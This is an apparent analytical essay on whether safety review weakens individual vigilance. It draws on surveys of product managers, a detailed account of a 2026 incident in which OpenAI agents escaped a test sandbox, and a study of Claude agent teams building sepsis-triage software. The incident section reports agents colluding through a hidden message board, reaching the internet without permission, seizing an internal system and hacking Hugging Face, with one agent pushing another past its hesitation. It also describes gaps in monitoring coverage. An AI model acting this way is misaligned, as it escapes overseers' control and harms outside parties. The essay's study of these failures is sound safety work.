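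Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, argue that a person's profession and institution shape which concerns that person recognises as ethical. This would explain overlooked harms without assuming that review weakens anyone's sense of responsibility. They interviewed 14 people who build or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, a field full of people with strong moral commitments. For example, some systems look for signs of trafficking in escort advertisements, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer may treat the choice of signs as a technical question about data, even though a bad choice could expose people to surveillance. Making her feel more responsible might not be enough, because she would also need to learn to see the ethical question.

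The literature can't show which explanation matters most. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know much more about what practitioners say than about whether review changes what they do. Practitioners themselves find responsibility hard to assign. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals and identified assigning responsibility as one of the four main challenges people face in making sense of AI.

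### Product managers and generative AI

Smith and colleagues studied product managers. In earlier research, engineers and ethics specialists had described product managers as gatekeepers who can decide what a company launches. All 25 interviewees worked in the United States, and 80% worked in the technology industry. A large technology company had sent the invitation to its employees and partners. For the survey, Smith and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half said they were product managers, and almost a quarter said they worked in product marketing. Google funded the research.

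The interviewees thought of themselves more as "guardrails" who upheld standards that senior managers had set, not as gatekeepers. Some, usually at larger and more specialised companies, believed that other teams were making sure the company used AI responsibly. The manager who trusted that his colleagues had "already approved this" had just mentioned the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passed through before reaching the market.

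Together, the interview studies describe a chain of people deferring to one another. Engineers expect product managers to decide, while product managers look to senior managers or specialist teams. The specialists can only advise, and a director like Siva points to the launch review. Each of them may understand the organisation chart correctly, and a harm can still reach the public without anyone feeling responsible for stopping it.

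Trust in others was one obstacle, and companies' practice of tying promotion to product launches was another. One interviewee described the frustration of people who could not get promoted because they could not launch. A manager whose promotion depends on launching has a strong reason not to look for problems, whether or not a review team exists.

In the survey, 76.57% of respondents said that a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. The question was about what responsible use of AI involves, not whose job it was to prevent harm. Only 17.16% reported a lack of clarity about expectations or about the subject's relevance to their own role, which is closer to felt responsibility. In the same list of challenges, 27.39% ticked "None". Added to the 76.57%, this comes to more than 100%, so at least 12 people must have ticked both, evidently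 because they were not reading carefully.

About 80% of respondents had adopted at least one of eight responsible practices. Almost half had taken steps to protect private data, 38.3% had asked about a model or its data to understand possible problems, and 14.2% had done adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues then examined whether people were more likely to report each practice if their company had certain features, adjusting for company size and industry.

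| Feature of the respondent's company | Smallest odds ratio | Largest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders committed to responsible AI | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible AI principles | 1.83 (protecting private data) | 7.06 (ethics training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (audits) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

All these associations were statistically significant. Clear incentives were also associated with most of the practices, but not reliably with protecting private data or making AI systems more transparent.

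According to the paper's abstract, leadership commitment and principles make some practices "up to fourteen times more likely". But the 14.44 figure is for policies, and it is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without a policy do adversarial testing, their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%, so people at companies with a policy would be about nine times as likely to test. The estimate must also be imprecise, since only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any adversarial testing.

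### Why the interviews and the survey point in different directions

In the interviews, some managers explained their own inaction by saying that other teams were handling the matter, which suggests crowding out. The regressions suggest crowding in, because people at companies with more formal arrangements reported doing more. Both effects could occur together. If a new policy made adversarial testing routine, the survey would record the extra tests, but it might take an interview to reveal that some managers had stopped thinking about other harms.

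Neither method shows that formal review caused anything. Smith and colleagues do not report how many interviewees relied on other teams, and they could not observe the same managers at a company without such teams. A manager who says "I trusted the reviewers" may be telling the truth, or may have been too busy and be giving a more respectable reason.

The survey compares companies with and without formal arrangements, but it does not isolate the effect of those arrangements. Conscientious employees may persuade their company to adopt a policy, in which case the good practice came first. They may also be more likely to know that a policy exists. Since each respondent described both the company and their own conduct, this would strengthen the association between policies and good conduct even if the policies had no effect. Most importantly for the question of formal review, none of the company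 features in the survey was a review gate, and a company can have admirable leaders and a detailed policy without giving anyone the power to delay a product.

Some of the eight practices, such as ethics training, are also poor measures of vigilance. Asking about a model's limitations is a better measure, because an individual can do it without a budget or a specialist team. People at companies with committed leaders, principles or policies reported asking more often too, although the associations tended to be weaker for small individual actions like this. The survey therefore offers modest support for the idea that formal commitments encourage people to look for problems themselves. One interviewee gave a possible explanation, saying that when leaders insist on care, it "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about".

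Technology companies are unusually well placed to test this because they already try new features on randomly chosen users. A company could introduce formal safety review to its product teams in random order and count the problems each team finds before the reviewers see its product. If teams with formal review found fewer problems on their own than teams still waiting for it, and their products were equally risky, that would be good evidence that review weakens a team's own sense of responsibility.

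Few of the people Smith and colleagues studied are likely to have built frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Participants only had to use generative AI in their work, and using a chatbot was enough. The survey's most common industries were information technology (20%), manufacturing (16%) and retail (12%). One interviewee complained that he could not find out what biases or values were in the models his company used. A researcher at the laboratory that made such a model can examine it far more closely, so more harm could result if she became less vigilant. Deng and colleagues found that generative AI in general remained under-studied, and they call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different habits.

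## Safety review inside frontier AI labs

In May 2026, some AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began leaving messages for one another in an internal system meant for another purpose. These agents are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An internal team saw an agent leaving messages and also saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the training and testing continued. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

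OpenAI reviewed the safety of its models through an advisory group, written danger thresholds and a board committee. But most of that review covered models it was preparing to release, and the agents ran mainly on a research model it never meant to release.

### Who evaluates, who advises and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's main rules on dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Like most responsible AI teams, the group can only advise, but its members probably have more influence than a specialist who tests a hiring tool shortly before launch.

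Under its framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It also requires safeguards during development, regardless of its release plans, but only for models that reach the "Critical" level. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. Before deployment, OpenAI tests models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or other weapons, and for signs that people could lose control of them. OpenAI decides in advance which test scores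 would raise concern, but the final decision also depends on a broader judgement, which can include advice from outside experts.

If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. An engineer could then watch for those conditions, but only if someone shows her the record.

The same document requires little of ordinary engineers, who appear in it mainly as a source of incident reports. It lists "employee escalation" as one of several ways OpenAI might learn of a safety incident, alongside automated monitoring, complaints from users, regulators and the press. Once someone raises a possible incident, a separate response plan sets out how to judge its severity and which teams to notify. OpenAI assigns responsibility for complying with the law to two of its companies, one American and one Irish. Its internal rules may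 well require more of staff.

OpenAI has since extended review to earlier stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

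According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI said in November that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside the research environment, and another before its release to outside users. In the first review, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

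Other frontier companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, finds that companies commonly commit to halting development if a dangerous capability emerges before they have the right safeguards. They also specify when they will test models, which can include during training, and plan for internal and external oversight. In 2025 Anthropic's policy left the main decisions to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Google DeepMind sent its plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal councils for approval.

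In all three companies, specialists evaluate the model and a small number of senior people decide. That makes sense for release decisions, which need a view of the whole company. But a commitment to halt development depends on somebody noticing when it is time to stop, and the people who work with a model every day usually rank far below those who make that decision.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

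The July attack arose from a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. It switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities.

OpenAI's August technical report gives the main dates. The accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some detail.

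| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The summary mentions no halt |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
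| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system | They took the system offline and repaired it, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced that somebody had broken into its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents' activity | They stopped the tests, found the connection and told Hugging Face |

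OpenAI therefore confirms that a team saw the message board in May, but only partly confirms that staff failed to tell senior management. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. The team that saw it in May may have told nobody, or may have told somebody who did not pass the news on.

The message board remained in use for about six weeks after the sighting. By 5 July at least two groups in the company, the May team and the June responders, had seen it, but the leaders of the response still did not know about it. They repaired what looked like a security fault. The repair incidentally deleted the messages, but the agents had built a new board by 8 July.

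OpenAI says that nobody had yet understood what the board and the internet access meant for containment or for alignment, which is whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. A security team can fix a flaw correctly without asking why agents were cooperating to exploit it. The local reviewers of the bird flu experiments left a similar gap.

It is unclear who decided in June that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that it could, but according to OpenAI's technical report, they gave advice. If they only advised, someone else could have stopped the test and may have treated the advice as the decision.

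### Reasons for the agents but not for the staff

According to OpenAI's summary, one agent reasoning about the attack wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

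There is no such record for the staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially no reasoning by the company's employees. Readers can learn why an agent went ahead with an attack on another company, but not why the on-call staff thought the test could continue.

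The independent investigation did not fill this gap. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their aim, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was to understand how the models had behaved. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) cites METR's finding that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack.

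The investigators also could not explain the staff's first response, because the period they examined began weeks after the sighting in May. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which presents the same findings on Redwood's website, gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July.

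### Employees who raised the alarm

Months before the Hugging Face incident in July, two OpenAI employees warned top executives in writing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no security measures. This account comes from a New York Times article of 29 September by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, the opening of which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

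These two employees had stayed vigilant. They noticed a weakness, reported it to people with the power to fix it, and were overruled. The weakness also appears to have been real. OpenAI had software that checked its models' reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. The company later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

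The Times saw messages that support the two employees' account, though both had an interest in how the story came out. The employees had warned about monitoring in general but had not predicted this attack. The executives may have had other reasons for going ahead, but the reply the Times describes was about the schedule, not whether the monitoring was good enough.

In November the state of California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The state can win its case without showing which of the two happened, but judging whether review weakened vigilance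 requires knowing. Staff who missed the signs may have been relying on others to look, or may not have understood what they were seeing, while staff who ignored them knew of the danger and gave priority to something else.

The complaint is one side's account in a lawsuit, but it quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After years of formal review, these people evidently still saw the danger as their concern. They may not be typical, since the most worried employees are the most likely to speak out.

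### Better review for releases than for training

Models in OpenAI's products operate under standing instructions, safety filters and an automatic reviewer that examines what they are about to do. The test environment had none of these safeguards. After the attack, OpenAI found that putting a model in the normal ChatGPT setup could make it more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

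The written rules leave a similar gap. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules may not apply to the research model that did most of the damage.

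An engineer could easily misjudge how much of her work these safeguards cover. OpenAI's software already monitored many of the company's frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. The company had also tested the sandbox and considered it sound. An engineer who knew this might reasonably have assumed that the software was monitoring her test too. Had there been no monitoring anywhere, she would have known that she had to watch the test herself.

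Partial coverage can mislead engineers. Suppose a company has 100 runs with one problem in each, and its engineers catch half of the problems on their own. The company then installs software on 80 of the runs, where it catches 90% of problems. If the engineers know which runs the software covers, they can safely stop looking at those and stay alert on the rest. If they don't know, they may relax everywhere and catch only a quarter of the problems on their own.

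| | Caught in 80 monitored runs | Caught in 20 unmonitored runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software, engineers catch half | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Software, engineers stop looking only at monitored runs | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Software, engineers relax everywhere | 74 | 5 | 79 |

In the last row, the company catches far more problems overall than it did without the software, so its managers might conclude that monitoring has worked. But it catches only half as many in the unmonitored runs. If those runs include the tests in which the company has deliberately switched off other safeguards, as at OpenAI, it now catches fewer problems where the danger is greatest, even though the total has improved. It is not known whether any OpenAI engineer reasoned this way.

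A release review would also be unlikely to catch some of the causes. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The first message, in May, came from an agent whose task depended on a file it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but agents that rarely gave up took greater and greater risks to complete them.

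A useful test needs some tasks that no model has yet solved, so many failures do not prove that the test is faulty. Telling a hard task from a broken one requires knowing the task well. The engineers who build and run a test can do this better than the Safety Advisory Group, so the group's review cannot easily replace the engineers' own vigilance.

### Why the work went on

At least four things could explain what happened in May and June. Staff may have relied on other people or on automatic safeguards, felt pressure to keep to a schedule, not known what the rules required, or been afraid to speak up.

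The May team noticed the messages, so it was still looking. If OpenAI's safeguards led the team to skip anything, it was the next step, making sure that the right people knew. The team could easily have assumed that they already did, because agents that reach the internet without permission are an obvious matter for a security department, and OpenAI had one, with monitoring tools and staff on call. In Darley and Latané's experiment, each witness could likewise assume that somebody else had already gone for help.

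Diffusion of responsibility explains the decision on 27 June less well, because judging such alerts was the on-call staff's own job. Their advice could still have affected other people. An engineer running the test would have heard that specialists had investigated the message board and seen no need to stop, and she might then have put any doubts aside. This would be crowding out only if she had doubts and would have acted on them without that advice. OpenAI's account does not establish either point.

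The executives' reply to the two employees is direct evidence of deadline pressure, but it concerns an earlier warning and does not show what the May team or the on-call staff were thinking. Testing resumed only two days after OpenAI took the damaged system offline, which might reflect a tight schedule or just a sincere belief that the repair had worked. After the attack, the company paused some training and, in late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It was evidently willing to accept long delays once the danger was undeniable, but an odd message in May left room for doubt.

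Pressure and reliance on others may also reinforce each other. An engineer who would lose a week by stopping a run has a motive to believe that somebody else is dealing with the problem, as does a product manager whose promotion depends on a launch.

OpenAI blames weaknesses in its own procedures for responding to early warnings and passing them on, and says that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that its existing rules on these points were unclear.

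This explanation fits the facts well, since the same news reached two groups and went no further. But it also suits OpenAI, because a company can rewrite a procedure more easily than it can admit that its executives put the schedule first. Clearer rules would not have helped the two employees in the Times story, who already knew whom to tell.

Fear is the explanation with the least support in this case. The two employees were willing to write to top executives. They later spoke to the Times without permission, so they had reason to be careful with journalists, but that is weak evidence that they feared their managers. The specialists in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* ran personal risks when they spoke out, so fear may matter elsewhere in the industry. At OpenAI, futility seems at least as likely an explanation. An employee who had heard that executives brushed aside two colleagues might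 not fear reporting an odd message, but could well doubt that it was worth the trouble.

Based on the published evidence, unclear procedures best explain what happened in May and June, and deadline pressure best explains how executives treated the earlier warning. Displaced vigilance may have contributed to both, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. The team's messages from May might settle this. If somebody wrote that the security department must already know, that would suggest diffusion of responsibility. A remark about losing the run would suggest deadline pressure, and a question about whom to tell would suggest unclear rules. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs.

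Each cause needs a different remedy. Whistleblower protection helps people who are afraid, and authority to stop work helps people whose managers would overrule them. Neither helps an engineer who wrongly believes that a monitor is watching her test.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change for ordinary staff may be a new default for the most severe alerts from monitoring software. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. In June the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is reason enough to stop, so a responder does not have to prove that something is dangerous or defend the delay to a manager. However, OpenAI describes the rule as applying to automatic alerts. An engineer who notices something the software missed still has to rely on the general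 procedures for raising concerns.

OpenAI also required monitoring of a model's written reasoning in any training run or test where the model uses tools and is as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This rule covers runs like ExploitGym, which the earlier monitoring missed. It is also easier for engineers to remember than a list of the runs the monitoring software covers.

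In September, soon after the new system was introduced, monitoring software detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In May, work had continued after a team saw agents reach the internet. By September the company had new rules, but it had also just been through an embarrassing attack and would have found a second one very hard to explain. Because software caught the problem, the case also does not show whether engineers had become more alert.

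By November OpenAI had automated more of the response. If a frontier research model reaches the internet, the system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. A central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to break out of the sandboxes, to find weaknesses before another model does. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

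The software should make the work safer even if engineers become less watchful, provided that it catches most of what they would have caught. But engineers could keep reading their logs and pay less attention to them, as people apparently did when they inspected circuit boards after a robot had. OpenAI improved its monitors by studying this incident with hindsight, and warns that future incidents may not resemble it. The absence of an alert may therefore be very weak evidence that no new kind of misbehaviour has occurred.

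Employees can now also flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This gives engineers a recognised way to press for openness. But the group also advises on which safeguards a model needs, so it may have to judge whether to disclose an incident that shows its own advice was inadequate.

### Outside assessors and staff surveys

In November OpenAI also invited outsiders to examine its work over a longer period. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in the pilot. The arrangements include discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes. The assessors will mainly examine models, safeguards and monitoring systems, but their conversations with staff could produce an account of how people decide whether to raise a concern, which the August investigation lacked.

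Surveys have contributed little so far. The survey by Smith and colleagues probably reached few people who train frontier models. The employees' warning that California quotes is not a survey, because it records only the views of those who chose to make it.

A good survey inside a laboratory could still help to separate unclear rules from fear as reasons for silence, and show how many people overestimate their protection. The people running it could ask engineers whether monitoring software covers their current run, then check the answers against the company's records. They could also ask whether engineers know who can stop a run, and whether they have ever kept a concern to themselves and why.

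Even an anonymous survey could not show that review had made a lab's engineers less vigilant, because the lab would have no unreviewed engineers to compare them with. Engineers who are afraid to speak openly may not trust a promise of anonymity, and those who left over safety concerns will not receive the questionnaire. People may also misjudge themselves, as the students in Darley and Latané's bystander experiments apparently did.

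OpenAI already attacks its own sandboxes to test them. It could also run a drill by planting harmless signs of misconduct, such as a note from one agent to another, in the logs of some runs. It would truthfully tell a random half of the engineers that software is monitoring their run, and tell the other half nothing. If the engineers who were told about the monitoring report fewer of the planted signs, knowing about the safeguard has made them less vigilant.

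## Review designs that keep researchers responsible

If knowing about a safeguard makes an engineer less watchful, a company can design review to give her reasons to keep looking for problems, rather than abolish the safeguard and lose everything it catches. Reviewers can ask her to analyse the risks before they do, and question how she reached her conclusions. The company can keep her answerable after approval, give her the power to stop work, and hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second. Hardly anyone has compared these arrangements with ordinary review, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, laboratory experiments and other industries.

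### Writing the risk analysis first

In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) suspect that the focus on review boards encourages investigators to leave the ethics of their work to regulators. Three of the four researchers belong to Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which tries to return that responsibility to investigators.

The ESR deals with the harms to society that IRBs leave out. A researcher applying for a participating grant writes a statement of what could go wrong, who might suffer and what she will do about it. A panel from several disciplines asks questions, comments on her precautions and points out risks she has missed. She revises her plans, and receives the money only after completing the process. If the panel still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

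An IRB application also starts with something the researcher wrote, but its questions mostly concern known requirements such as consent. In the ESR, she has to work out the dangers herself. That should counter a compliance mindset, because she has no list of conditions to satisfy. It may also reduce diffusion of responsibility, since she has to take a position before any expert gives an opinion.

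Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, requires the ESR process for some of its grants. It reports that by late 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals (Stanford HAI, 2024). One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor its users, and the panel encouraged them to go further. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help. This looks like crowding in, although the people who run the ESR chose the example.

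Michael Bernstein and the ESR's other founders surveyed participants after the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Stanford University reports that 58% (about 15 of 26 people, with a margin of error from 37% to 77%) felt the process had influenced their project's design. All respondents were willing to submit future projects, but this means little when the grant depends on it. The survey had no comparison group, and a researcher can improve her design without becoming more alert to harm once the work begins.

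Stanford HAI believes the ESR process may have a lasting effect on how researchers approach their work. The ESR could test this with its own files, because its staff record the risks that each applicant and each panel raise. Applicants who identify more of the risks unaided the second time they apply have probably learned something, while those who identify fewer may be relying on the panel to find them.

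NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a less demanding approach. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, and in 2021 it replaced the statement with questions on a checklist. Here too the researcher writes first, but usually after she has finished her experiments, when it is much easier to change what the paper says about harm than to change what she built.

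Evidence from ICLR, a similar conference, suggests that authors do just that. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. In the next public version, 217 showed no change related to the concern, and another 153 had mainly changed their wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changed the methods or procedures in question, for example by removing information that identified people. Some of the flags may have been mistaken, and the sample leaves out any authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But the 17% may also overstate the effect of the flags, because some authors could have made the same changes anyway.

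Grant applications come early enough to affect the research. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl et al., 2021) points out that funders' wording tends to focus on benefits to the public, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harms.

The main burden of the ESR is the time it takes from experts. Waeiss and colleagues say the challenge is to handle many more proposals without turning the process into a perfunctory checklist. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects, so applicants could easily learn to paste in a standard paragraph about it.

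Researchers also generally do poorly at spotting ethical issues in their own research, according to evidence cited in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts*, a study of European grant proposals. The ESR now gives applicants examples of common risks and questions to consider, such as what would happen if their tool malfunctioned. These prompts help beginners but may also limit what they think about. A researcher could partly avoid this by listing risks herself before she reads the prompts.

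### Explaining one's reasoning to a stranger

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that only a particular kind makes people think harder. People become more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, want an accurate answer, and care more about how people reached a judgement than about the judgement itself.

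People who know what their audience thinks tend to say what it wants to hear, and people who have already committed themselves look for ways to defend what they did. Ordinary safety review encourages both. The applicants Shore described try to guess the committee's preferences, and most researchers meet their reviewers only after designing a project they badly want to start.

One of Tetlock's experiments shows why timing matters. Students read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict, or who learned only after reading that they would have to, gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Students who knew from the beginning avoided this mistake. Similarly, an engineer who learns only after a test run that she must account for it can improve her explanation, but she can no longer pay closer attention during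 the run.

A later experiment is closer to her situation. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave wrong advice. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This suggests that accountability can keep people vigilant even when they know software is also checking for problems.

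Holding people accountable for their results sometimes works better than asking about their reasoning. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who had to answer for their results were more accurate than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and both groups did better than those who answered for neither. But forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while serious accidents are so rare that a careless engineer can go years without one. Reviewers therefore have to ask about her reasoning unless they create results to judge her by, for instance by planting harmless faults in her logs to see whether she finds them.

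The ICLR papers show that when accountability comes late and then ends, its effects may not last. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. One author described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 researchers Nishi's team invited agreed to an interview, so their explanations may not be typical.

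Good questioning needs a reviewer who understands the work, and such people are busy. In a small laboratory, everyone also knows what the head of safety worries about, so the audience's views are largely known. Choosing the questioner at random from other teams would help. Accountability can also backfire. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which irrelevant information swayed accountable people more easily, apparently because they were trying to consider everything. An engineer who feels she must mention everything may write a long document in which the main danger is hard to find.

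### One person who stays answerable

After the financial crisis of 2008, senior British bankers could often avoid blame by saying that a committee had made the decision. The Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in 2016, makes this harder. Each bank has to tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager in charge of that area, even if a committee approved the decision. They must show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

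In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a bank regulator, later fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not ensured that the bank obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. His position was much like that of an engineer whose project has passed review. Other people had said the system would work, but he still had to find out whether they had good reason to think so.

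It is harder to tell whether the regime makes managers more careful in general. In the regulator's 2020 evaluation, most surveyed firms said behaviour had improved, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this. Because the regime began covering insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019, researchers could compare conduct at firms already covered with conduct at firms not yet covered.

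The "reasonable steps" test could also encourage a compliance mindset, because a manager who fears a fine may concentrate on collecting signed assurances. Scapegoating is another danger. Besides TSB itself, the regulators appear to have fined only Abarca, although the bank's board had also approved the move. Abarca at least held a senior post. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a worse case, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. An engineer whose manager can overrule her would be in that position if she alone signed the form.

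The senior leader in charge of a training run answers directly for its safety case and for the response to any incident under OpenAI's new guidelines for frontier training, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The company also counts this in the leader's performance review. That person can probably delay a run, which a junior engineer often cannot. It would be safer to base the performance review on how quickly leaders report and deal with problems than on how many incidents they have. The policy on dangerous biological research instead requires the investigator to stop and report, since she is more likely to see the first signs of trouble.

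### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of naming one person, but with AI agents in place of people. The agents, which were Claude models, were asked to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient even if nobody received unnecessary treatment. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

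In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. With Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete system. When they noticed patients coming to harm, they were also less likely to try to fix the problem, and sometimes treated it as another agent's job.

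Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The safety lead was one of the coding agents, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the project manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after allowing for whether any agent tested the system, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

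| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the safety lead's gain disappears in the last column, which suggests that the lead helped by getting somebody to test the system and fix what was wrong. The document's gain hardly changes, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made agents more cautious in their own part of the work without making them look beyond it. Combining the two was the most reliable arrangement, while the document alone helped modestly and inconsistently.

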